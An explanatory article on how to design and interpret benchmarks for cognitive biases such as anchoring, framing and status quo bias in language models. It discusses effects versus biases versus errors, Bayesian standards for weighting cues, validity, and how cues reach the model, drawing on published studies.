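# How to design and judge benchmarks for cognitive biases in language models

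## What a cognitive-bias benchmark measures

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in human judgement to depart from a standard of good reasoning, such as logic, probability theory or consistency. Psychologists usually detect one by changing a detail that should not affect the answer to a question and checking whether people's answers change. A cognitive-bias benchmark applies the same procedure to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer a written prompt. The benchmark consists of a set of questions in several versions, rules for presenting them to the model, and a formula that turns the answers into a score. The element that differs between versions, called the cue, may be a number, a way of describing the options, or a default choice.

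Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, take biased reasoning to mean systematic deviation from "normative forms of processing". They cite one published list of 42 biases in social judgement alone and another of 53. One of the best-known biases is anchoring, in which a number pulls a later estimate towards it.

### The wheel of fortune

The standard demonstration of anchoring comes from Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 paper *Judgment under Uncertainty*. Participants estimated various percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. Before each question, the experimenter spun a wheel of fortune in front of them, and it stopped at a number between 0 and 100. Participants first judged whether that number was higher or lower than the true percentage, then gave their own estimate by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was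 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65, even though the wheel carried no information about the United Nations. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the gap.

This experiment reveals anchoring only through a comparison between groups that answered the same question after seeing different numbers. A single answer isn't enough, because a participant who answered 45 after seeing 65 might have believed 45 all along. Every benchmark for anchoring in language models uses some form of this comparison.

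Tversky and Kahneman attributed such results to heuristics, the rules of thumb people use to estimate uncertain quantities, rather than to plain stupidity. They described heuristics as generally quite useful but sometimes the source of severe and systematic errors. One heuristic is to start from a number at hand and adjust it, which goes wrong because people typically adjust too little.

### From experiments to prompts

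Many classic experiments consist of a short written scenario and a question, so a researcher can paste them into a language model almost unchanged. In an early example, *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) submitted 12 scenarios from the psychological literature to OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3. They marked whether each answer was correct and whether a human might have given it. Where an experiment offered only a correct option and the usual human mistake, they added a third option that was neither.

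One scenario was the "Linda problem", which describes an outspoken, politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or both a bank teller and an active feminist. The second cannot be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. GPT-3 chose the second, as people tend to. Six of the model's 12 answers were correct, and the other six were mistakes people commonly make.

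Binz and Schulz nonetheless did not conclude that GPT-3 could pass as a human participant. The scenarios were famous, so they might have appeared in its training text. Small changes to the problems also made its answers less humanlike. One of the original problems concerns a city where 15% of the cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked for the probability that a cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. In a card-selection puzzle, it picked the right two cards when the prompt listed the cards as A, K, 4, 7, but a wrong pair when the order was 4, 7, A, K.

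They then moved to problems that a program could generate in large numbers, including more than 13,000 choices between gambles. They also compared GPT-3's answers to pairs of carefully chosen gambles, following Kahneman and Tversky's work on risky choice, and found three of the six biases that Kahneman and Tversky had identified in people. One was a framing effect, in which the model's preferences changed depending on whether the same kind of choice was described as a gain or a loss.

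*Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models* (2023) reported four effects from human psychology in GPT-3, but no anchoring. A later review, *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), credits Binz and Schulz with finding anchoring in GPT-3, although none of the 12 scenarios in their 2022 text is an anchoring task.

The next step was to replace the handful of famous scenarios with templates. For *Instructed to Bias* (2024), Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues wrote prompts with blank slots for products, prices and probabilities, then filled them with many different values. For choices between phones alone, four templates yielded 120 prompts without the cue and 1,440 with it. They found three biases in several model families, and the biases were stronger in models with instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests.

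Templates made much larger tests practical, such as the battery of 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) covers only eight biases, but across 45 models and more than 2.8 million responses. Anchoring has also been found in newer models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) treats it as established behaviour and looks for the internal components responsible for it. In a typical question from that paper, the true answer is 27 days, and the low and high anchors are 15 and 49.

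### Effect, bias and error

As the tests grew, their terminology remained imprecise. *Cognitive Effects and Biases in Large Language Models* (2026), a conference tutorial by language-technology researchers and a cognitive psychologist, argues that researchers studying language models often confuse cognitive effects with biases and overlook what may be useful in the effects. The criticism is fair, and a third notion also needs to be distinguished from these two.

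- An **effect** is a change in the answer when the cue changes.
- A **bias** is an effect that should not be there, because the cue gives no good reason to change the answer, or a systematic change larger or smaller than the cue warrants.
- An **error** is a gap between the answer and the truth.

An invented example shows how they can differ. Suppose a benchmark asks a model for the length of a river that is 200 km long. One version of the prompt includes the number 300 km before the question, and another includes 133 km. A number used this way is called an anchor. The two anchors are off by about the same ratio, since 300 is 1.5 times 200 and 200 is about 1.5 times 133. The table gives four ways a model might respond to the higher anchor. Each answer is an average over many repetitions.

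| Where the 300 km comes from | Answer without it | Answer with it | Effect? | Bias? | Error in the answer with it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw | 200 km | 230 km | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A random draw | 170 km | 200 km | Yes | Yes | No |
| A random draw | 150 km | 150 km | No | No | Yes |
| A usually reliable guidebook | 170 km | 260 km | Yes | No | Yes |

In the second row, the model underestimates the river's length on its own, and a random number then raises the estimate to the correct value. An accuracy score would show an improvement, but the answer is right by luck. A random draw of 133 km would presumably have moved the estimate further from the truth.

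In the third row, the model is wrong by 50 km every time, regardless of the anchor. A statistician might still call these answers biased, because the statistical bias of an estimate is its average deviation from the true value. *What Does It Mean to be Biased* (Hahn and Harris, 2014) treats the psychological and statistical notions separately, and a benchmark has to do the same. A model that consistently underestimates the lengths of rivers has inaccurate knowledge of rivers, which is not evidence of how it responds to cues.

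The guidebook in the last row is wrong about this river, but the model has no way to find that out. Giving weight to a usually reliable source is sensible, so the model changes its answer for a good reason and still ends up wrong. How much weight the guidebook deserves is a separate question, and in this row we assume the model weighted it correctly.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between biased processes and biased outcomes. Thomas Kelly, in a book reviewed by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, defines bias as a systematic, non-random departure from a norm or a standard of correctness. A biased coin fits this definition, but on any given toss it can still land the way a fair one would. Another reviewer of the book, in Public Discourse (2023), gives an example of each mismatch. A sample from one city that happens to mirror the whole United States is an unbiased outcome of a biased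 process. A randomly generated description of the reviewer's own philosophical work could easily exaggerate its importance, which would be a biased outcome of an unbiased process.

Some bias tests have no correct answer, so they measure inconsistency rather than error. Itzhak and colleagues offer a model two phones, one at $130 with a quality rating of 40 and one at $350 with a rating of 60. Either choice is defensible. Another version of the prompt adds a third phone, which costs $438 but has the same rating as the $350 phone. If this addition makes the model switch from the cheapest phone to the $350 one, the researchers count the switch as bias.

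### The quantity behind the score

The river question is one item with three versions, called conditions: no anchor, low anchor and high anchor. The version without an anchor is the control condition, which should differ from the version under test only in the factor being studied. Tversky and Kahneman needed separate groups of people for their different numbers because people would remember the first number they saw. The same language model can answer every condition if the researcher starts a new conversation for each one and no memory carries over.

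A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time. It builds its reply piece by piece, assigning probabilities to the possible next pieces at each step. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice among them is. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable piece, and Binz and Schulz used that setting to get deterministic answers from GPT-3. At higher temperatures the replies vary, so researchers send the same prompt many times and use the average answer to represent the condition.

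Suppose five replies to the river question without an anchor are 160, 170, 170, 175 and 175 km, an average of 170 km. Five replies after a random anchor of 300 km are 190, 195, 200, 205 and 210 km, an average of 200 km. The estimated effect of the anchor on this item is 30 km. A researcher who had taken only one reply from each condition, and happened to get 175 and 190 km, would have reported an effect of 15 km.

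For a whole benchmark with *n* items, write *A*ᵢ for the average answer to item *i* with the cue and *B*ᵢ for the average answer in the control condition. The quantity sought is the mean of the differences:

effect = (1/*n*) × [(*A*₁ − *B*₁) + (*A*₂ − *B*₂) + … + (*A*ₙ − *B*ₙ)]

Items in different units need a common scale before they can be averaged. Choices are simpler to score because shares of answers are already on a common scale. Itzhak and colleagues take the share of cue prompts on which the model picks a target option and subtract the share of control prompts on which it picks the same option. If the model picks the target on 90% of cue prompts and 70% of control prompts, the score is 0.20.

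The benchmark estimates how much the cue changes the answer on average, for a stated set of items, prompts and settings. The change can be attributed to the cue only if nothing else differs between the conditions. It is just as important to limit the estimate to the stated items, prompts and settings, as the reordered cards showed. Collecting more replies about one river makes the estimate for that river more precise, but provides no information about the effect for other rivers, let alone for prices or probabilities.

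### Validity

A benchmark can compute this average correctly and still mislead people who base claims on it. The score is valid for a claim if it supports that claim. Binz and Schulz give the example of the horse Clever Hans, which sixteen academics certified in 1904 as able to do mathematics. The horse did give correct answers, but after years of systematic tests, the scientist Oskar Pfungst showed that it was reacting to the people watching it, not doing arithmetic.

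The same score can be valid evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. The 30 km in the river example supports the narrow claim that a random figure of 300 km raised this model's answers to this question under these settings. It gives little support to the claim that the model is prone to anchoring in general, and even less to the claim that it reasons as people do. Prior exposure also threatens validity, because a model trained on accounts of the wheel-of-fortune experiment may recognise it and therefore reproduce or avoid the published result.

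A study can detect a real shift in a model's answers but attribute it to the wrong feature of the prompt, and so name the wrong bias. Earlier studies reported that language models favour answers made of common words, and called this common token bias. Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Interpretability in Large Language Models*, found that some of these effects came from primacy and recency, the tendencies to favour whatever comes first or last.

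The river item therefore raises all the decisions that a benchmark designer faces. The designer must decide whether 300 km is a random draw or a plausible report, since that determines whether moving towards it is a mistake. The number can appear in a comparison question, as in 1974, in a passing remark, or in an earlier turn of the conversation. The control prompt has to match the anchored prompt closely enough that only the anchor can explain the difference. The benchmark also needs other questions, some that the model can answer exactly and some that it can only guess at. The designer must fix and record the model version, the temperature, the room for reasoning before the answer, and the answer format. The designer also needs a formula that puts 30 km on a common scale with the results from other items, and must decide, preferably before running any prompts, which claim the resulting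 number could support.

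## Deciding when a response to a cue is an error

In the river example, moving the estimate towards 300 km was a mistake when the number came from a random draw but sensible when it came from a guidebook. To identify bias, a benchmark therefore needs a standard for how far the answer should move. The answer should not move at all if the number gives no information about the river. Otherwise, the right amount of movement depends on how reliable the number is and how much the model already knows.

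*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* defines anchoring as the pull of an irrelevant number on a later judgement. Whether a number is irrelevant depends on where it came from, and the model can judge this only from the prompt. A prompt's relevance condition is whether it presents the number as irrelevant, for example as a random draw, or as a plausible source of information, for example as a figure from a reference book.

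### How far the answer should move

We can use Bayesian statistics, the mathematics of updating beliefs on evidence, to calculate how far the number should move the model's estimate. To do this, we need to know how uncertain the model was before it saw the number, called its prior uncertainty, and how far the source's figures usually lie from the truth.

For lengths, prices and populations, it makes sense to measure both on a logarithmic scale, because errors in such quantities tend to be proportional. On this scale, guessing 400 km for a 200 km river is as large an error as guessing 100 km. If the guidebook's errors have a standard deviation (SD) of 0.4 in natural logarithms, about two-thirds of its figures fall within a factor of 1.5 of the truth, since e^0.4 is roughly 1.5.

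If both uncertainties follow a bell curve on this scale, and the guidebook errs independently of the model and equally often in both directions, the best estimate is a weighted average of the two logarithms. Each gets a weight in proportion to its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance (the SD squared). For the cue, this simplifies to:

weight on the cue = prior variance / (prior variance + cue variance)

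A model with accurate estimates of river lengths might have a prior SD of 0.2, so its weight on the guidebook should be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2. A model with poor estimates might have a prior SD of 0.8, so its weight should be 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.16) = 0.8. A random draw is like a source with infinite variance, so its weight should be 0 for any prior SD. The table applies these weights to a model that would answer 170 km without a cue.

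| Model and source | Range the model finds likely (about two-thirds) | Right weight | Best estimate after 300 km | Best estimate after 133 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-informed model, guidebook | 139–208 km | 0.2 | 190 km | 162 km |
| Poorly informed model, guidebook | 76–378 km | 0.8 | 268 km | 140 km |
| Either model, random draw | Either of the above | 0 | 170 km | 170 km |

The anchoring index, the usual measure of anchoring, is the difference between the estimates under the high and low anchors divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the estimates differ by as much as the anchors do. When the index is calculated on the logarithms of the estimates and anchors, its value for an ideal reasoner in this example is the weight in the table.

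An index of 0.8 is therefore right for the poorly informed model with the guidebook, but it is four times the right value for the well-informed model with the same guidebook. If the number was drawn at random, the whole 0.8 is bias. An index of 0.2 is too low for the poorly informed model with the guidebook, because it means the model is neglecting good evidence.

Benchmark designers rarely know the SD of the model's prior. They can't reliably estimate it from the spread of repeated answers, because a model can give the same answer every time to a question nobody could answer with certainty. Random cues avoid this problem because the right weight to give them is 0 for every prior.

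### Hints that carry information

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. They took their 62 questions from an earlier experiment in which people played a game of predicting everyday events. Each question had three hints. The control prompt contained only the first hint, one test prompt added the second, and the other added the third instead. Lou and Sun ran every prompt 30 times.

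One question was what Tesla's share price would be at 1 pm the following Tuesday. The first hint was the price at the same time the previous Tuesday, $334.34, and the added hint was either that day's low, $326.00, or its high, $343.55. Another was what the temperature in Ottawa would be on Sunday. The first hint was the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and the added hint was a prediction from someone named Tom (60°F) or Sally (76°F). Lou and Sun call these predictions expert opinions.

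They set aside eight questions with an irrelevant first hint, which left 54 questions, or 162 comparisons across the three models. In each comparison, they checked whether the average answer was higher with the higher hint. They report 11 exceptions, nine of them from GPT-3.5. Their printed results contain more, with 14 differences in the opposite direction and another eight that round to zero. In the other 140 comparisons, including all 36 with expert opinions, the average answer was higher with the higher hint.

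This is good evidence that the hints had an effect but weak evidence of a bias, because the hints were informative. A prediction for Sunday is evidence about Sunday's temperature, and a forecaster would be wrong to ignore it without reason. Sensible use and overuse of a hint shift the answer in the same direction, so the direction alone cannot show which one occurred.

The size of a shift is also not enough to tell whether it is an error. GPT-4's average answers differed by $4.20 on the Tesla question, about 24% of the gap between the hints, and by 12.7°F on the Ottawa question, about 79% of the gap. The larger share may be appropriate, since a forecast for the day in question is more informative than last week's low. But it may also be far too large, since the prompt gives no reason to trust Sally. We would need to know how accurate such predictions usually are, and how accurate the model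 is without them, to decide.

Lou and Sun also compare GPT-4's average anchoring index of about 0.45 with 0.61 in the human experiment, and conclude that hints influence people more than they influence GPT-4. That may be true, but it doesn't mean people are more biased. They may have known less about the questions than GPT-4 did, and so had better reason to use the hints.

The spread of replies is a poor measure of uncertainty, as the control answers show. In 78 of 108 control experiments with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the 30 replies hardly varied. On the Ottawa question, GPT-4 answered 68°F every time, which was the previous Sunday's temperature. If we treated these replies as a prior, GPT-4 would be certain of the temperature, and any attention to Tom or Sally would be irrational.

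One of Lou and Sun's remedies was to include both added hints in the same prompt. When one hint was above the control answer and the other below it, GPT-4 returned almost exactly to that answer, 68.5°F in the Ottawa case. When both hints were on the same side, its answer still shifted. On one question, its average was 6 in the control condition and 10 with both hints. Lou and Sun describe the control answer as free of bias, so they count the second result as a failure of the remedy. But anyone who treats hints as evidence would show the same pattern, because hints cancel out only when they point in opposite directions.

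The eight questions they set aside don't provide the missing test of irrelevant anchors either, although Lou and Sun report that anchoring was not significant there. Only the first hint in these questions was irrelevant. For example, one question asked how many upvotes a post on the forum Reddit would receive. The irrelevant hint was the forum's number of subscribers, but the high and low hints were the most and fewest upvotes among its last ten posts, which are highly relevant. The study therefore never compares the effects of a high and a low number that the prompt presents as random.

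### Thorstad's defence of the models

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more general version of this objection in *Cognitive bias in large language models*. Researchers who call models biased usually mean that the models depart from good reasoning, and he judges their claims in that sense. Because many philosophers doubt that norms of reasoning apply to language models, he uses a substitute test, which counts a model's response as biased if the same response would be biased in a human. He argues that several of the accusations fail this test.

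Thorstad starts with psychologists' definitions of anchoring, some of which require the anchor to be arbitrary and others its influence to be disproportionate. Under either kind of definition, a person must misuse the number, not merely rely on it. House buyers will pay more for a property when an experimenter raises its listing price, but listing prices carry information about value. Thorstad writes that calling this a bias would confuse anchoring with "the simple process of learning from evidence".

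His main example is a 2022 study of code-writing models by Jones and Steinhardt. They put extra code in front of each programming problem, starting with up to eight lines of the correct solution and ending with tempting but wrong lines. OpenAI's Codex and Salesforce's CodeGen then solved fewer problems and often copied the wrong lines, which Jones and Steinhardt treated as anchoring.

Thorstad replies that the added code was relevant, since part of it was correct. Jones and Steinhardt would therefore have to show that the models relied on it too much, which they did not try to do. He adds that even if the code had been irrelevant, using it would not have shown that the models erred. Developers had trained them mostly on helpful prompts, so it was reasonable for the models to treat everything in a prompt as being there for a reason. Readers of a research paper similarly presume that the author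 has not lied about the studies in it.

Requiring proof of overuse is reasonable, and the requirement applies equally to Lou and Sun. The presumption of relevance is a weaker defence in this example because each prompt also described what the program should do and gave examples of correct inputs and outputs. A careful programmer would presume that the extra code was helpful, then check it against the examples and discard the wrong lines, so the initial presumption does not excuse keeping them.

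Thorstad's other cases show that the problem extends beyond numbers. Lin and Ng trained GPT-3 to classify descriptions of drug pairs into five categories, then replaced the medical terms with "N/A". They argued that an unbiased model would now choose each category 20% of the time, and counted any departure as bias. But 85.2% of the examples in the dataset belonged to one category, "no interaction". Thorstad argues that, without other information, the model should favour that category. The uniform standard also depends on an arbitrary choice of categories. If Lin and Ng had merged the other four categories into one, the supposedly unbiased share for "no interaction" would have risen from 20% to 50%.

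He goes further and suggests that the model relied too little on what it had learned. After training on all 25,296 examples, it chose "no interaction" 72% of the time, below 85.2%. The results with less training fit this suggestion less well, since the share was nearly 98% after 100 examples. But his objection to the 20% standard does not depend on this suggestion. Lin and Ng measured a real pattern against the wrong standard, and more data would not have corrected that error.

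Kahneman once complained that defenders of human rationality recognise only "pardonable errors by subjects and unpardonable ones by psychologists". But in *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, a summary of an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad (2024) accepts that some biases are real and gives framing as an example. In Tversky and Kahneman's scenario, a disease threatens 600 people, and two programmes are described either by how many people they would save or by how many would die. Talboy and Fuller found that models, like people, preferred different programmes under the two descriptions. Thorstad considers this effect genuine and undesirable, since the programmes had not changed.

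The same reasoning makes it hard to defend a model that follows an explicitly random number, because such a number has no evidential value. Thorstad himself says of the wheel of fortune that there is no good reason to start from the belief that the answer equals the number on the wheel. He doubts that people in such experiments do start there and adjust, because studies that traced their thinking found no sign of it. But the number's influence is unjustified however it comes about.

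### The same number from two sources

A benchmark can apply this reasoning by asking the same question twice with the same number, described once as a random draw and once as a plausible report. These matched variants should differ only in the number's stated source. If the model's answers move toward the number only when it is described as a report, the model is responding to the source. If they move equally in both variants, the number alone is enough to shift them.

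Experiment A in Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, a preprint from November 2026, does this. Its design draws on anchoring experiments with people. Jhang names AnchorBench, which also separates plausible from irrelevant anchors, as the most relevant earlier work on language models. The experiment used 50 factual questions with numerical answers, 30 from an existing dataset and 20 newly written. As in the river example, the high anchor was 1.5 times the true answer, and the low anchor was the true answer divided by 1.5.

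Jhang tested each question under five conditions. The first had no anchor. In the next two, one with a high anchor and one with a low anchor, Jhang presented the anchor as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and asked whether the true answer was higher or lower. In the last two, Jhang attributed the same numbers to a "reliable reference source". Every condition was run in two answer formats, a single number and a set of five weighted estimates, for ten prompts per question.

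Jhang calculates an anchoring index on the logarithmic scale for each source, then subtracts the index for random anchors from the index for plausible ones. The difference is the model's source selectivity. A model with an index of 0.6 for the reference source and 0.1 for the random generator has a selectivity of 0.5.

Selectivity alone can be misleading. It is 0 both for a model that ignores every anchor and for one that copies every anchor regardless of source. A model with indices of 0.9 and 0.5 has the same selectivity as one with 0.4 and 0, although only the first is influenced by random numbers. The index for random anchors shows whether there is a bias, and selectivity shows whether the model's response depends on where a number came from.

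The results varied widely between models. Qwen3-8B, a small model that Jhang ran without a reasoning stage, had an index of about 0.946 for random anchors when it answered with a single number. The high anchor was 2.25 times the low one, so at this index the model's answers after the high anchor were typically more than twice those after the low anchor. When the model gave five weighted estimates instead, its index fell to 0.338. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the same change of format raised the index from 0.039 to 0.197. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices when they answered with a single number.

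These figures are descriptive, because the list of statistical tests that Jhang fixed before collecting the main data included none for Qwen3-8B. Jhang tested random anchors on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and gpt-oss-120b and found no significant effect, which does not prove that there was none. Jhang dropped from the list the anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and for Gemini 3.8 Flash at two settings, because a trial run had suggested that these models already knew the true answers.

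The decision to drop them follows from the formula for the right weight. If the model knows the answer, its prior variance is close to 0, and so is the right weight on any source. As Jhang points out, such a model may reasonably ignore both anchors, so its low selectivity is not a fault. High selectivity doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because the "reliable" figures in Experiment A were wrong by a factor of 1.5 every time, and following the reference source leads away from the truth. Invented quantities raise the opposite difficulty, since a model may be rational to follow the only number it has, as Bose (2026) grants in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*.

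The two variants may not match exactly. Jhang mentions the higher-or-lower question only when describing the random anchors. If the prompts with the reference source lacked that question, the variants differed in two respects, and selectivity would combine the effects of the source and of making the comparison. A stricter version would include the question in both variants or in neither.

### Whether the model believes the number is random

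Tversky and Kahneman's participants watched the wheel spin, whereas a language model is only told that a number is random, and there might be reason to doubt this. In ordinary conversation, people rarely mention a number just before a question unless the number is relevant to the answer. Asking whether the river is longer or shorter than 300 km makes the number seem even more relevant, since people don't normally ask for pointless comparisons. Thorstad's presumption of relevance could therefore extend to a number that the prompt describes as random.

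The Bayesian example can be used to estimate how large an index this could justify. Suppose that, after reading the prompt, the model assigns a 10% probability to the number actually being a report as reliable as the guidebook. If the right weight on such a report is 0.8, the right weight on this number is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. A small probability that the label is false can therefore justify a small index, such as gpt-oss-120b's 0.039, but not Qwen3-8B's 0.946. That would require the model to assign a probability of about 95% to the label being false and also give the number full weight.

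The choice of anchor affects how strongly a model should suspect that a supposedly random number is a disguised report. Suppose the prompt says that a generator picked a number between 1 and 10,000 and got 300. A model that expects the river to be about 170 km long might find it odd that the draw came so close. With a prior SD of 0.8, the same guidebook is about 12 times as likely as the generator to produce a figure near 300. A model that began with a 5% suspicion should therefore raise it to about 39% and give the number a weight of about 0.3.

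When designers call an anchor "random" but set it close to the truth, its closeness is some evidence that it isn't random. One solution is to draw the numbers at random, state the range, and keep only the draws that land far from any sensible answer. A draw of 9,000 km would give the model no reason to treat it as a hint about the answer, so any pull towards it would be harder to excuse. However, distant anchors may pull less strongly than close ones, so a benchmark should ideally include both.

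It also helps to ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the draw gives any information about the river's length. If it answers yes, it has misunderstood the prompt or does not believe it. If it answers no but its estimates still shift with the draw, distrust becomes a less convincing explanation, although a model's answer about a prompt may not match how it uses that prompt.

Another approach is to tell the model to ignore the number, which changes what counts as an error. Lou and Sun tried this with their expert opinions. On the Ottawa question, the experts' predictions differed by 16°F, and GPT-4o's average answers differed by 15.3°F without the instruction and 15.6°F with it. The model failed to follow the instruction, although using the predictions was not necessarily poor forecasting, because they were still informative. A benchmark should report this kind of failure separately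 from the effect of a random number.

### Defaults and advice

Cues other than numbers can also carry information. People can have good reasons to stay with the current state of affairs, or with an option someone has selected for them, though psychologists often treat this tendency as status quo bias. Switching can take time or money, the current arrangement may have worked well, and a default may reflect the judgement of whoever set it. If the only information in a prompt is "she currently has plan A", all of these reasons remain possible, and a model that favours plan A may be responding to any of them.

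According to Jhang, earlier prompts often mixed status quo labels, preselected defaults and implied endorsements. Earlier results also conflict. Malberg and colleagues found that the models they tested preferred change on average, while Horton and colleagues found a preference for the status quo in their experiments.

In Experiment E, Jhang separates these cues. Each of the 32 items describes a person choosing between two everyday options, and the model states the probability that a given option is better for that person. In one version, the prompt labels one option as the status quo but says the label was assigned at random. In another, it shows a form with one option already filled in and says this was also random. A third version gives the advice of an independent adviser who has reviewed the person's circumstances. Switching costs nothing in any version, and each cue favours one option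 in one prompt and the other option in another.

The effect of each cue is the difference between the model's answers to those two prompts. If the model gives option A a 54% chance of being better when A is the default and 50% when B is the default, the effect of the default is 4 percentage points. Advice is included to check that the model can respond to a relevant cue at all, and Jhang required it to have an effect of at least 5 points.

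Advice passed this check in all six model configurations, and its effects were large. Several of the average effects of random labels and defaults were small, and none of the planned tests confirmed an effect of either. One would expect this pattern from models that respond to information and disregard arbitrary labels. But Jhang warns that the tests do not establish that random labels and defaults have no effect.

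Jhang states that the label is random and that switching is free, which removes the legitimate reasons to keep the default, so any remaining effect would be hard to defend. Real forms seldom include such an explanation, which limits how far the results apply to ordinary defaults. The model was also judging which option was better for someone else, so the results do not show whether it would keep a default when making the choice itself.

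## Choosing how the cue reaches the model

We call the way a cue reaches the model its pathway. Jhang's experiment on defaults picked an option at random and either put a label on it or gave the model a form with that option already filled in. The 300 km in the river example could appear in a comparison question, a passing mention, an earlier turn of the conversation, a suggestion from the user, or a document supplied with the prompt.

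The pathway matters because the same shift towards 300 km can have different causes. The model may copy the number simply because it is there. It may infer that the number is relevant because the writer of the prompt included it. It may defer to the person who suggested the number, or stick to a figure it has already given. Each pathway makes some of these causes more likely than others, so a result from one pathway may not hold for another.

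### Five routes for one number

According to Jhang, AnchorBench, the 2026 benchmark by Borjigin and colleagues, takes both relevance and pathway into account. The table applies that idea to the river question, using prompts that are invented, not taken from AnchorBench. Each prompt ends by asking how long the river is.

| Pathway | Irrelevant number | Plausible number |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison question | "A random-number generator produced 300. Is the river longer or shorter than 300 km?" | "A reference book gives 300 km. Is the river longer or shorter than 300 km?" |
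| Passing mention | "I'm on the number 300 bus, thinking about rivers." | "I'm looking at a map where the river seems to run for about 300 km." |
| Earlier turn | The user asks for 120 + 180, and the model answers 300. | The user asks about a neighbouring river, and the model answers 300 km. |
| User's suggestion | "I drew 300 out of a hat, so I'll say 300 km." | "I measured it on a map and got about 300 km." |
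| Document | A report on the river has "Form 300" at the foot of each page. | A report on the river gives its length as 300 km. |

Reading across a row shows whether the model responds to the relevance of the number. Reading down a column shows whether the pathway matters, but this comparison is harder to make fairly. The comparison question with the random number contains 300 twice, one of those times in kilometres. The bus number has no unit, and the form number may be hundreds of words away from the question. If the comparison question moves the answer more than the bus number does, the cause could be the act of comparing, the repetition, the unit or the distance. To compare pathways, a designer should keep the repetition, unit and distance as similar as possible, for example by giving the number once and in kilometres every time.

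Some combinations also sound unnatural, since few people would propose a length they had drawn out of a hat. The prompt is still useful because the user admits that the number is worthless. If the model's answer moves towards 300 km anyway, the model can't be treating the suggestion as good evidence unless it treats the story about the hat as false, so deference and copying become more likely explanations.

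### Telling the causes apart

If a model copies the anchor, its answer should equal the anchor. Bose found that gpt-oss-120b nearly did this on questions about invented quantities, where the median anchoring index was between 0.90 and 1.01. On general-knowledge questions, the median was exactly 0. Labelling the experiment as an anchoring test slightly raised the index for invented quantities. Bose at first described the pattern as mechanical, but then gave equal weight to the rational explanation mentioned earlier.

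In a stable 3 to 4% of Bose's items about invented quantities, the model instead rejected an implausibly small anchor and gave an estimate many orders of magnitude above it, which a model that always copied the anchor would not do. Bose therefore reports the median index and gives the rate of these outliers separately.

Counting exact matches has a weakness too, since it can miss answers that a cue influenced. In a later stage of Jhang's study, smaller response scales sharply reduced how often answers matched a cue in the prompt, yet the answers were further from the correct probabilities. Jhang leaves open whether the models copied less or whether the new scale made some numbers less accessible as answers. Suppose a prompt mentions 37% and the model must answer on a scale from 0 to 10. It can't answer "37%", but the cue can still lead it to answer 4.

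To test for inference from relevance, the designer can change only what the prompt says about the number's origin, as in the matched variants of the previous section. Deference needs a different comparison, because a model that gives more weight to an expert than to a beginner may be using good evidence about reliability. A more telling test would keep the expertise constant and change whose view it is, for example by comparing "I'm a hydrologist, and I think it's 300 km" with "A hydrologist I've never met thinks it's 300 km". If the model moves further towards the user's view than towards the stranger's, reliability is a poor explanation for the difference.

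A researcher can test for consistency by controlling the earlier turn. Many interfaces for running language models let the researcher write the model's previous reply as well as the user's messages. One version of the conversation can include a model reply that gives the river's length as 300 km, while another has the user report the same estimate from a different model. Only the estimate's apparent author changes. Even so, the model may treat its own estimates as more reliable than another model's, which would make some of the difference in its answers reasonable.

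A model's earlier answers can also influence its later ones within a single reply. In Jhang's five-estimate format, the model writes each estimate with the earlier ones in its context, so the five are interdependent, as Jhang notes. If the first estimate is close to the anchor, it can act as a further anchor for the other four. But seeing earlier answers can also help. In another of Jhang's experiments, the model gives the probability of one statement and of that statement combined with another, either in separate calls or together. When it gets both statements together, the model can compare them and may avoid the error of rating the combination as more likely.

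### Comparison questions and bare numbers

The comparison question is the classic pathway because Tversky and Kahneman used it with their wheel. Simply Psychology's *Anchoring Bias & Adjustment Heuristic* describes two competing explanations of why anchors influence people. The first, from Tversky and Kahneman, is that people adjust too little from the anchor, which is easiest to see when they supply the anchor themselves. The second is selective accessibility. To judge whether a river is longer than 300 km, people consider the possibility that it is about that long, which brings to mind facts that fit a long river. Those facts then affect their estimate. On this account, much of the anchor's influence comes from the comparison, so a number that people don't compare with anything should have less influence.

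Huang and colleagues' SynAnchors dataset (*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, 2025) separates semantic priming, where the number is related in meaning to the quantity the model must estimate, from numerical priming, where a number simply appears beforehand. Comparing the two could test whether selective accessibility explains anchoring in language models, since it predicts a weaker effect from numerical priming. A weaker effect would show that the type of priming matters, but it wouldn't confirm selective accessibility, because models might instead treat a number tied to the question as more likely to be relevant.

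Jhang reports that Huang and colleagues tested 11 models and found that larger models and reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were less susceptible to anchoring. Jhang took 30 questions from the semantic part of SynAnchors and used comparison questions to present the random anchors. The near-zero indices for some models therefore come from a method that one might expect to produce a relatively strong effect. For the same reason, the index of 0.946 for Qwen3-8B should not be read as the effect of any stray number in a prompt.

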